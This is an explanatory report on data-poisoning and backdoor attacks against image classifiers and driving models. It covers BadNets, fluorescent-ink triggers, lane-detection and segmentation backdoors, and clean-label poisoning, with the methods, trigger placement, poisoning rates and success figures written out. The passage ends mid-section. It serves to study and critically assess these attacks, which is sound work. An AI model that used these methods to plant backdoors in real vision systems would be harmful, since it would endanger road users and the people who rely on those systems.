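# Data poisoning: attacking a machine-learning system through its training data

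## What data poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, so that the trained system makes mistakes that suit the attacker. The usual example is a car whose camera sends pictures of road signs to a classifier, a trained system that assigns each picture to a class such as "stop" or "speed limit 45". Somebody has added doctored pictures to the classifier's training data, so it mistakes certain stop signs for speed-limit signs. In the popular account, the attacker is an outsider who plants the pictures in a public image library, and the developer never notices. That account combines four claims: that a classifier will learn from bad examples, that a feasible number of them is enough, that an outsider can get them into the training data, and that ordinary testing will miss the result.

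Data poisoning is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of systems built from data. Much of the field's current vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It first divides attacks by when they happen, separating poisoning, which happens while the system is learning, from attacks on a system already in use.

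### How a classifier learns from labelled pictures

A developer starts with a training set of pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with a label $y_i$, the class that someone has recorded for it. The classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that turns a picture's pixel values into a probability for each class. Its parameters, $\theta$, are adjustable numbers, and a large image network has millions of them. They start at more or less random values, so the probabilities are useless at first. Training means changing the parameters until the output agrees with the labels.

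To do that, the training program needs a measure of disagreement, the loss. In words, the loss is the average, over all training examples, of a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the recorded label. In symbols:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A common choice for the penalty $J$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. If a picture is labeled "stop" and the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The program calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves each one a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

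Nothing in the formula refers to real road signs. The label is the program's only information about what a picture shows, and if a picture of a stop sign carries the label "speed limit 45", the penalty shrinks as the output approaches "speed limit 45". Suppose an attacker adds $m$ examples $(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$ to the $n$ honest ones. The program then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} J\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j\big)\right]$$

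and the attacker's examples count on exactly the same terms as everyone else's. The fraction $m/(n+m)$ is the poisoning rate.

What the attacker gains depends on whether one set of parameters can make both sums small. If 10 of 100 practically indistinguishable pictures of stop signs are labelled "speed limit 45" and the rest "stop", no parameters can fit all 100 labels. With the logarithmic penalty, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, so it still answers "stop" and the attacker has achieved little. But if the 10 mislabelled pictures share a visible feature that the other 90 lack, the classifier can fit all the labels by answering "speed limit 45" when the feature is present and "stop" when it is absent. The training program will tend to find parameters that do this, because they lower the whole loss.

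Before release, the developer checks the classifier on a test set of labelled pictures held back from training. They are held back because a classifier can get its training pictures right by memorising them, without learning anything more general. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unmanipulated test pictures that it classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is a good measure of performance on pictures like those in the test set, but it doesn't measure performance on kinds of pictures that the test set lacks.

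Data poisoning changes only the data a machine-learning system learns from and leaves its code alone. Other attacks exploit a flaw in a program's code to make it do something its author did not intend, for instance by sending an input too long for the memory set aside for it. In a poisoning attack, the training program runs as written and lowers the loss as designed, so a programmer could read every line of it and find nothing wrong. Even the finished classifier works in the normal way. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of hidden behaviours in neural networks, points out that these networks are meant to detect properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently. The difference between poisoning and exploiting a code flaw affects how attacks are reported and repaired, and how the law applies to them.

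### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Vassilev, Oprea and their co-authors sort attacks by the damage the attacker wants to do. An availability attack aims to make the system useless to the people who rely on it. An integrity attack aims to make the system produce particular wrong outputs chosen by the attacker. Privacy attacks, which extract information from a system, are a separate matter. Poisoning can serve either of the first two aims.

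Indiscriminate poisoning, which the NIST taxonomy lists as "availability poisoning", lowers a classifier's overall accuracy. For example, an attacker might swap the labels on thousands of training pictures of road signs so that the classifier confuses stop signs, yield signs and speed limits. This takes almost no knowledge of the system, but it can require a great many swapped labels. Vassilev and colleagues also note that a developer who monitors the usual performance figures will normally see them drop.

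Targeted poisoning causes an error on particular inputs, which the attacker does not alter when the system is in use. For example, an attacker might arrange the training data so that a classifier labels pictures of the stop sign at one crossing "speed limit 45" but still labels every other stop sign "stop". This is easy for an attacker who controls the training labels, because a few mislabeled pictures of the chosen sign are enough. Most research therefore studies the harder case, in which the attacker cannot control the labels.

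An attacker may poison training data because they cannot tamper with the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's mail. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can send its own to people inside an organisation, and those may end up in the data used to train the organisation's filter.

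Backdoor poisoning teaches the classifier a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a mark chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the road-sign case, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs that bear a small yellow square and the label "speed limit 45". The trained classifier handles ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies the marked ones. The attacker has deliberately introduced the peculiarity from the example of the 100 pictures. To exploit it, somebody also has to stick a yellow square on a real sign. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input.

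Sources define these terms differently. *Poison Frogs* reserves "targeted" for attacks on one specific test input, whereas NIST allows a small number of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides poisoning into two types and counts backdoors as targeted. In research on altered inputs, "targeted" usually means only that the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs. The rest of this report uses the NIST sense.

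Any claim that an attack works also depends on its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the design of the classifier. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows next to nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Researchers often study white-box attacks because they are the worst case for a defender, but success under those conditions is weak evidence that an attacker without inside knowledge could do the same.

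### The stop-sign stickers were not poisoning

The best-known pictures of a fooled road-sign classifier, which show a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it, are examples of an evasion attack, which changes the input to a finished system and leaves its training untouched. They come from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018). People often cite them as an example of data poisoning, but the researchers trained their classifiers without tampering and only then altered the sign.

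The mathematics turns the training problem around. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the program adjusts the parameters. Eykholt and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and adjusted the sign. They looked for a change $\delta$ to its surface that would make the classifier output a chosen wrong class $y^*$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

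The last term is the same kind of penalty as before, with the wrong class in place of the label. It averages over many views $x_i$ of the sign, from different distances and angles and in different light, because a pattern that works in only one photograph is useless on a road. $T_i$ rotates and scales the pattern to match each view. The mask $M$ confines the change to patches shaped like graffiti. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small, and NPS, the "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To choose where to put the patches, the researchers first let the change cover the whole sign, then recomputed it for only the areas where it had concentrated. The attack is white-box because it requires the classifier's parameters.

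The researchers tried it on two classifiers they had built. One, LISA-CNN, learned the 17 most common signs in a US dataset and reached 91% accuracy on its test set. The other, GTSRB-CNN, learned from a German dataset in which the researchers had replaced the stop signs with American ones, and reached 95.7%.

Eykholt and colleagues' laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the road test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it on a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier assigns to the class the attacker wanted. They counted a picture only if the classifier had correctly identified the clean sign under matching conditions, so that a bad angle alone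 could not produce a success.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Wrong class sought | Success in the laboratory | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster, subtle change across the sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers, abstract pattern | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers, graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | no figure |
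| Stickers, abstract pattern | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. With the abstract stickers, at 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The graffiti lettering failed at four of the five positions closest to the sign, but at only one of the ten farther away. The close-range failures offer little protection, because a car has to decide to brake well before it is 5 feet from the sign.

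A bigger caveat is that the researchers cropped each picture by hand, so the classifier always received a neatly framed sign. When they cropped roughly at random, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and mistaking "stop" for "yield" is dangerous enough for a driver.

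A real car has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it, which is a job for an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared within months as a reply, and Eykholt's group had shared data with the people who wrote it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a later paper on a related attack, accepts the result for the detectors of that time. Eykholt and colleagues answered that detectors were outside the scope of their experiment, and reported that an improved version of their method did fool YOLO, a widely used detector. The NIST taxonomy also lists ShapeShifter, a separate attack built for detectors, and rates detectors as harder to attack than classifiers. The sticker experiments are solid evidence about image classifiers that receive cropped pictures, and weaker evidence about whole cars.

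The stickers are easily confused with backdoors because both attacks make a classifier misread a stop sign that has something stuck to it. Eykholt's group had to search for a pattern to which an existing classifier happened to be vulnerable, whereas a backdoor attacker first picks almost any mark and then relies on training to create the vulnerability. A plain yellow square would very likely have no effect on an honestly trained classifier. *BadNets* makes the same distinction when it compares inputs like the stickers to bugs in models that nobody has sabotaged. Perfectly guarding the training set would not have stopped the stickers, and their success is no evidence that anyone can corrupt a training set.

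### From spam filters to deep networks

Attacks on learning systems began with junk mail. Many spam filters of the early 2000s weighed the words common in spam against the words common in legitimate mail. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described the general problem in *Adversarial Classification*. Data-mining methods assumed that the source of the data does not react to the analysis, but a spammer studies the filter and changes the mail accordingly. The paper treated classification as a game between the classifier and an adversary.

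That early work was mostly about evasion, which means getting a message past a filter that has already been trained. If the filter keeps learning, the same message can be both an attempt at evasion and a poisoned training example. When a recipient marks a message padded with innocent words as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and may start to block legitimate mail that contains them.

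Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against Polygraph, a system that used suspicious network traffic to derive signatures for recognising computer worms. The attackers fed it traffic with misleading patterns. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attackers wrote spam full of words from legitimate messages, so that a filter trained on it would reject legitimate ones. Both attacks were indiscriminate, and both assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

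The next step was to calculate the most harmful example instead of composing it by hand. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did this for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible on either side. The attacker adds one training point $x_c$ with a fixed label and wants the resulting classifier to do as badly as possible on a separate set of examples $(x_k, y_k)$, where each $y_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$:

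$$\max_{x_c}\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k\, f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

The summed quantity is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example that lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side. The problem is difficult because the classifier depends on the poisoned point, as the subscript in $f_{x_c}$ indicates. Moving the point changes the boundary that training produces, so one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

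Biggio and colleagues found a way to calculate which direction to move a training point when attacking this type of classifier. This is possible because the conditions that define the classifier's best boundary also determine how the boundary shifts when a training point moves slightly. The attacker first copies an example of one class and gives it the label of the other. The attacker then retrains the classifier, calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the copy a small step that way, and repeats these steps until the loss barely increases.

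They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training examples. In the runs they show, a single poisoned digit raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Giving one digit the wrong label without altering its image did much less damage. In the calculated pictures, a 7 labeled "1" gradually straightens at the bottom until it resembles a 1.

One bad example in about a hundred is a poisoning rate of 1%, and an error rate several times higher is a large effect for so small a change. But a training set of 100 digits is tiny, and results varied considerably between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small samples. They also assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set, which they called generally unrealistic. They suggested that a real attacker could use a substitute set of similar data.

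Extending these attacks to deep neural networks, which have many layers of parameters, took another five years. Their training provides no simple condition for the best solution that an attacker could use to calculate the effect of one example. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) instead traces the steps of training backwards to calculate how the final loss depends on a poisoned example. It reports the first proof of concept against a convolutional network, the standard type for images, trained from end to end. Earlier work had attacked a simpler stand-in that learned from the network's internal features. In further tests on spam and malware data, with up to 20 poisoned examples, the examples calculated against one simple classifier also harmed others and had a noticeable effect on neural networks. An attacker might therefore partly succeed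 without knowing exactly which classifier the developer uses.

*BadNets* came out in the same month, August 2017, with a recipe that needed no such calculation: a visible mark and a wrong label.

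## Experiments with a poisoned stop-sign classifier

A visible mark and a wrong label can be enough to poison a classifier. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, and collects 900 pictures of each. An attacker adds 100 pictures of stop signs with a yellow square stuck on them, all labeled "speed limit". The training set now holds 1,900 pictures, and the poisoning rate is about 5%.

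The classifier might learn the honest rule, which is to label every picture by its sign alone. It might instead learn the square rule, which is to label any picture with a yellow square in it "speed limit" and every other picture by its sign.

| Pictures | Number | Recorded label | Honest rule | Square rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 900 | stop | stop | stop |
| Speed-limit signs | 900 | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |
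| Stop signs with a yellow square | 100 | speed limit | stop | speed limit |
| Labels matched | | | 1,800 | 1,900 |

The square rule fits the data better, and the loss reflects that. A classifier that ignores the square is in the same position as the one with 10 mislabelled pictures in 100: the best it can do is to give "stop" a probability of 0.9 for all 1,000 stop signs. Even if it makes no error at all on the speed-limit signs, its average loss is

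$$\frac{900\,(-\ln 0.9) + 100\,(-\ln 0.1)}{1900} \approx 0.17$$

A classifier that uses the square can bring the loss as close to zero as the training program cares to go.

The developer runs a test on 1,000 ordinary pictures, none of which contains a yellow square. The two rules give the same answer on every picture, so their clean accuracy is identical, and it would still be identical on a million such pictures. If three of the 1,000 showed a stop sign with a yellow square, the scores would differ by 0.3 percentage points, and few developers would investigate a difference that small.

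Someone has to train a real network to find out whether it would learn the square rule, because this arithmetic doesn't settle the question. The network might memorise the 100 poisoned pictures, which fits the labels just as well but is useless to an attacker who needs the trick to work on new pictures. Or it might learn too broad a rule, such as "anything yellow means speed limit", and then make mistakes that the ordinary test would catch.

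### Digits, then road signs

In *BadNets*, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University started from a thought experiment with two networks, one that classifies the input and one that only checks for the trigger. A final layer would output the classifier's answer unless the trigger was present, in which case it would output the answer the attacker wanted. An attacker can't normally build this, because the customer chooses the network's design and would notice an extra part. So the researchers asked whether a single network of ordinary design could do both jobs with the right parameters.

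Their first test used handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel pictures. A network trained without poisoned data got 99.5% right. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or, in other runs, a small pattern of bright pixels there. The researchers had checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary picture, so no unaltered picture could set off the backdoor. They copied a random share of the training pictures, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the attacker's label, and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

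The experiments covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. With the single-pixel trigger, the backdoored networks misclassified ordinary digits at most 0.17 percentage points more often than the network trained on clean data, and sometimes slightly less often. They failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of marked digits. In a harder version, the trigger changed every digit's label to the next one up, so the network had to recognise the digit to give the label the attacker wanted. That worked on more than 99% of marked digits, and the error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the clean network.

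The figures come from pictures that the networks had not seen in training, so the networks could not have memorised them. The researchers also looked at the filters in the first layer, which are small patterns that the network compares with each patch of the picture, and found some that appeared to recognise only the trigger.

The digit test is easier than a real road scene because the trigger always occupies the same pixels, at the same size and brightness, on an otherwise black background. For a more realistic test, the researchers used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The network was Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. It had to find the sign by itself, so the test avoids the hand-cropping that weakened the sticker experiments.

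The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers pasted them digitally near the bottom of the stop sign. They could scale the trigger to the sign's size because the dataset records a box around every sign, but not its angle, so the trigger always faced the camera squarely. They relabelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained one network per trigger.

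| Network | Ordinary stop signs | Ordinary speed-limit signs | Ordinary warning signs | Average on ordinary signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | no figure |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The attack success rate, in the last column, is high for all three triggers. The researchers also stress the column before it, which shows that average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, close to the 90.0% of the network trained on clean data. They concluded that the backdoored networks would pass a validation test.

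That conclusion is too generous, because accuracy fell sharply in one of the three classes. On ordinary speed-limit signs, it dropped from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A developer who had an honest network for comparison and checked each class separately would see the bomb's 12-point loss. The researchers discuss only the averages and do not explain the drop. Part of it may be chance, since the table describes one network per trigger, and training the same network twice rarely gives the same result. Differences of a point or two mean little in any case, because the honest network's accuracy on ordinary stop signs is 89.7% in one table and 87.8% in another.

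A second attack in *BadNets* helps rule out the possibility that the trigger fooled the network simply by covering part of the sign. This attack was meant to make the network assign a random wrong class to any sign with a yellow square on it. A network trained on clean data still classified 82.0% of the marked signs correctly, and 81.3% of the marked stop signs. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of the marked signs correctly. Covering part of the sign lowers accuracy by a few points, and the poisoned training accounts for the rest of the drop.

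In the network's last convolutional layer (the last layer that picks out visual features), the researchers also found three groups of neurons that were active when the square was present and inactive otherwise. This time, they found no filters dedicated to the square in the first layer. They suggest that because signs appear at many sizes and angles, the network may need several layers to recognise the square.

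The researchers tested the attack physically with a single photograph. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and gave the picture to the network, which classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a real piece of paper can trigger a backdoor trained with digitally pasted squares. However, one photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate, and the test did not cover rain, dusk or a moving camera.

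### The attacker in *BadNets* carries out the training

*BadNets* has a much more powerful attacker than the outsider of the popular account. A customer wants a network but lacks the computing power to train it, so the customer sends a design to a trainer, who returns finished parameters $\theta'$. The customer doesn't fully trust the trainer and keeps back a private validation set. The customer accepts the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches a threshold $a^*$:

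$$\mathrm{accuracy}(f_{\theta'},\, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*$$

The attacker is the trainer and may add any pictures and labels, change the settings of the training program, or write the parameters by hand, as long as the result keeps to the customer's design and passes the check. Only the private validation set is out of reach. The researchers acknowledged that earlier work on poisoning usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the data and no influence on the training program, but they argued that deep networks called for a different assumption because so many people were paying others to train them.

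Quartz, a news site that covered the work before peer review, listed the routes to a real attack in much the same terms. A cloud provider could sell a backdoored network, or a hacker could break into the provider's server and swap the network, or publish a backdoored one as open-source software. In all three cases the victim receives a finished network, and nobody contributes pictures to a library.

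In the stop-sign experiment, the researchers inserted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. An outsider might be able to do the same by contributing the same pictures, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers knew the whole training set and chose which pictures to copy. They also wrote the labels, and any human checker would have recognised the label on each marked stop sign as wrong. They do not state what share of the sign pictures they poisoned. In the digit test, they report success with poisoned pictures making up 10% of the training set, which would be a very large contribution from one outsider. In some of the digit runs, they also had to adjust the step size or the number of pictures per step before the training would settle, and an outsider has no access to those settings.

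*BadNets* is strong evidence for one of the four claims in the popular account, that a classifier will learn from bad examples. It also supports the claim about ordinary testing, as long as the developer looks only at the average. It provides almost no evidence about how few bad examples are enough or whether an outsider can get them into the training data.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

Developers seldom use a downloaded network unchanged. More often, they use transfer learning, keeping the layers that detect visual features and retraining the rest on new pictures, which saves time and requires less data. A poisoned download would be less of a worry if retraining removed backdoors.

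The researchers tested this by acting as an unsuspecting user would. They kept the convolutional layers of their backdoored US network and retrained its last three layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. They did the same with the clean US network for comparison. In further versions, they strengthened the backdoor before retraining. They multiplied the weights feeding into the groups of neurons that responded to the trigger by up to 100.

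| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Same, trigger weights × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Same, trigger weights × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Same, trigger weights × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without the amplification, the backdoor has only a weak effect. The network gets 61.6% of marked Swedish signs right, 8.6 points below the honest network on the same pictures. The trigger makes mistakes more likely, but the attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the network gives, because the layers that turned the trigger into a particular class are gone.

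The summary of *BadNets* gives an often-repeated figure of a 25% average drop in accuracy. That is the difference between 70.2% and 45.1%, and it depends on multiplying the trigger weights by 20. This step requires access to the finished network, so an attacker who can only contribute pictures to the training set cannot do it. *BadNets* reports that the step lowers accuracy on ordinary signs by 3%, but its table gives an accuracy of 68.3%, which is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 points below the backdoored network before its weights were multiplied.

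To find out whether a user might really download such a network, the researchers examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-trained networks, with 39 entries. Its index was a wiki page, which an attacker could edit to add a network or change a link. Many entries came with a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it, but 22 of the linked pages had none. One network's published checksum did not match its file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the owner had updated the file and forgotten the checksum. The mismatch was probably not the result of an attack, but the lack of comments about it is decent evidence that users weren't checking in 2017.

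### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

The physical test used only one photograph of a Post-it note, which left plenty of room for better tests. Later researchers have tried stickers, traffic cones, laser dots, footballs and balloons as triggers. One difficulty is that most of these triggers work on every passing car, and someone has to come back to remove them.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this with fluorescent ink. The ink is transparent in normal light and turns red under an ultraviolet lamp, so an attacker can paint the sign in advance and switch the trigger on from a distance. The trigger is a heart in the upper half of the sign. The researchers chose this shape by scoring real graffiti on criteria including how easy it is to copy and how little it interferes with reading the sign. They sized the heart to fit even a triangular sign, which makes it a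 sixth of the sign's width when the sign is as wide as it is tall.

To make the poisoned pictures, the researchers photographed the glowing heart under different lighting and at different distances. They then used a video program to generate intermediate images and pasted the results onto existing pictures of signs. This variation addresses a weakness of the digit test, where the trigger was always the same. A network trained on images of the heart in varied light is more likely to recognise it on a street.

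The experiments used two detectors, Faster R-CNN and a recent version of YOLO, and two vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. In the first of three kinds of attack, the model overlooks the marked sign. In the second, it mistakes a blank sign with a heart on it for a stop sign. In the third, it mistakes some other sign, such as a speed limit of 100, for a stop sign. A car relying on the model would then stop where it should keep going, whereas the usual example is a car that fails to stop.

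The main physical test used 104 photographs of marked signs 60 centimetres square. Success rates ranged from 94.23% (98 of 104) to 100%, and the detectors' accuracy on unmarked signs fell by only 0.14% on average. This is much stronger evidence than a single photograph, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Yuan and colleagues took the pictures with an iPhone from 5 metres away, with the lamp at the same distance and the surrounding light held at a fixed, moderate level. When they varied the distance, success fell sharply beyond 20 metres because the sign became too small in the picture for the models to recognise.

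Eight years after *BadNets*, Yuan and colleagues still assume an equally powerful attacker, one who fully controls the training and whose victim downloads the resulting model. Their experiment is good evidence that a physical mark on a real sign can trigger a backdoor, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could plant one through a public image library.

Work on lane detection comes somewhat closer to that question. A lane detector locates points along each lane marking in a picture of the road, which the car can use to steer. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) change only the training data and leave the training program alone. They assume that the attacker has access to the original training set and knows which model the victim will use, so the attacker still needs inside knowledge. The attacker poisons 10% of the pictures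 in each of two datasets, one with about 88,000 training images and the other with 3,600.

The trigger is something that belongs on a road, such as a patch of mud or a traffic cone of distinctive shape and colour. To decide where to put it, the researchers measure how sensitive an honestly trained detector is to each pixel. For the pixel at position $(i,j)$ they add up, over the colour channels $k$, how strongly the loss reacts to a small change:

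$$M(i,j) = \sum_{k} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}} \right|$$

They slide a window over the road surface, pick the place with the highest total, and have an image-generating model paint the mud or the cone there. Then they alter the recorded lane positions by shifting all lanes 60 pixels sideways, rotating them by 9 degrees, or removing them. Careful placement helps but isn't essential. With mud as the trigger and a detector called LaneATT, sideways shifts succeeded 74.2% of the time with the best position and 68.5% with a random one.

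For the physical test, Liao and colleagues put two types of cone on roads in four closed-off settings, by day and by night, and took 100 pictures. The sideways shift succeeded against LaneATT 57% of the time. They say a lower rate than in the digital tests is to be expected, because the detector had not been trained on pictures of those roads. When they added artificial rain, blur and obstructions to the pictures, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. They call these drops slight, though 8 to 12 points is a fair amount to lose from 57.

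The 57% also needs some care because, for this kind of attack, their success rate counts lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them. It doesn't mean that 57 pictures in 100 would send a car into the next lane. Still, this test is harder than the one with the ink, with more varied places and lighting, and the result is probably nearer to what an attacker would get outdoors.

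*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assumes the weakest attacker of the four. It studies segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of a picture, such as road, pavement, vehicle or person for a self-driving car. The attacker can poison some of the training pictures and their pixel labels, but doesn't know the design of the victim's model and has no other influence on its training. To choose a trigger, the attacker trains a stand-in model on similar pictures and uses it to search over shapes, sizes, positions and strengths.

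On a large set of driving pictures, the model gave between 91% and 98% of the targeted pixels the class that the attacker wanted. It labelled cars as people or road, empty road as cars, and pavement as road. As with the yellow square, the choice of mark made little difference, and a plain circle or triangle worked about as well as a Batman logo. The success rate varied much more with the object the attacker wanted to hide. With "road" as the wrong class, it was 94% for cars, 75% for pedestrians, 41% for motorcycles and 1% for trains. The researchers attribute the result for trains to how few of them the training set contains.

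This threat model is the closest to the popular account, but the headline figures match the results that Zhang and colleagues list for a poisoning rate of 20%, or one training picture in five. At 5%, the success rates for the same four attacks were still high, at 88% to 93%, but one picture in twenty is a lot for an outsider to supply and label. The triggers were also digital. The researchers call the attack practical because somebody could print the trigger and stick it on the back of a parked car, but they did not try this. Some of their figures suggest that a physical attack would take effort. Turning pavement into road worked on 49% of the pixels with one mark in the picture, and it took five marks to reach 93%. Hiding a car worked better with the mark in the middle of the car (94%) than elsewhere in the scene (70%).

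### From a misread sign to a car that fails to stop

All of these success rates measure a model's output on a set of pictures. Several more things would have to go wrong to cause an accident, and a 94% success rate on photographs could mean a much lower rate of missed stops, or conceivably a higher one.

The ink attack lost much of its strength beyond 20 metres, which matters because a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. Yuan and colleagues reply that failures at longer range do not reduce the threat, because a car decides what to do only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. That holds for their phone camera, since the models could not read the sign at long range with it. A car with a better camera might read the sign correctly at 40 metres and already be slowing down when the trigger begins to work, unless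 the better camera also makes the trigger work from farther away. At 30 kilometres per hour the stopping distance is about 12 metres, so the objection about range mostly disappears.

A car's camera also photographs the same sign many times. At 30 kilometres per hour, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would take about 54 as the car goes from 20 metres to 5 metres from the sign. If the software waits for most of the recent pictures to agree, occasional errors cancel out. That would protect the car against a trigger that works only now and then, but would help little against one that works nine times in ten. Neighbouring pictures also share the same light and angle, so their errors tend to occur together and are less likely to cancel out.

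The car may also have a map that records the stop sign or other sensors that detect crossing traffic, and in many cars a human driver is still supposed to be watching. A misread sign is most dangerous when the car relies on the camera alone. The type of error also affects the risk, since missing a stop sign can lead to a collision at a junction, while detecting one that isn't there can lead to a collision from behind.

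Yuan and colleagues cite the sign recognition in cars sold by Tesla, Nissan and Honda as a reason to take backdoors seriously, but the models they attacked were openly available ones that they had trained themselves. Testing a backdoor on a production car is much harder than testing an evasion attack, which anyone can do by putting stickers on a sign and driving a car past it. A backdoor's trigger has no effect until someone has poisoned the manufacturer's training data or replaced the model in the car. A researcher would need the manufacturer's cooperation or would have to install a backdoored model in the car, and installing one would not show whether an outsider could have poisoned the manufacturer's data.

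## Poisoned images that carry the correct label

The poisoned road signs described so far all carry wrong labels, which a reviewer who opened the pictures would notice even without spotting the trigger. The reviewer doesn't have to open every picture. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Tsipras, Turner and Mądry used the *BadNets* method to poison 100 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank all 50,000 by how badly they fitted their labels. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned pictures, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. About 80 poisoned pictures would remain, but a reviewer who finds 20 pictures labelled "bird" that obviously show something else will probably keep looking. *Invisible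 Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) still lists the mismatch between picture and label as the weakness of mislabelled poisons.

Clean-label poisoning removes this clue, because every altered picture still carries the label a human would give it. The attacker also needs no control over the labelling. A University of Maryland web page describes how this might work. An attacker leaves a picture online, a program collects it, and an expert labels it correctly and adds it to a dataset. This is almost exactly the popular account of data poisoning, so clean-label experiments are more directly relevant to it than *BadNets* is.

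### Feature collision

Most layers in an image network turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of those features, so two pictures with nearly identical features will usually be assigned to the same class, however different they look to a person.

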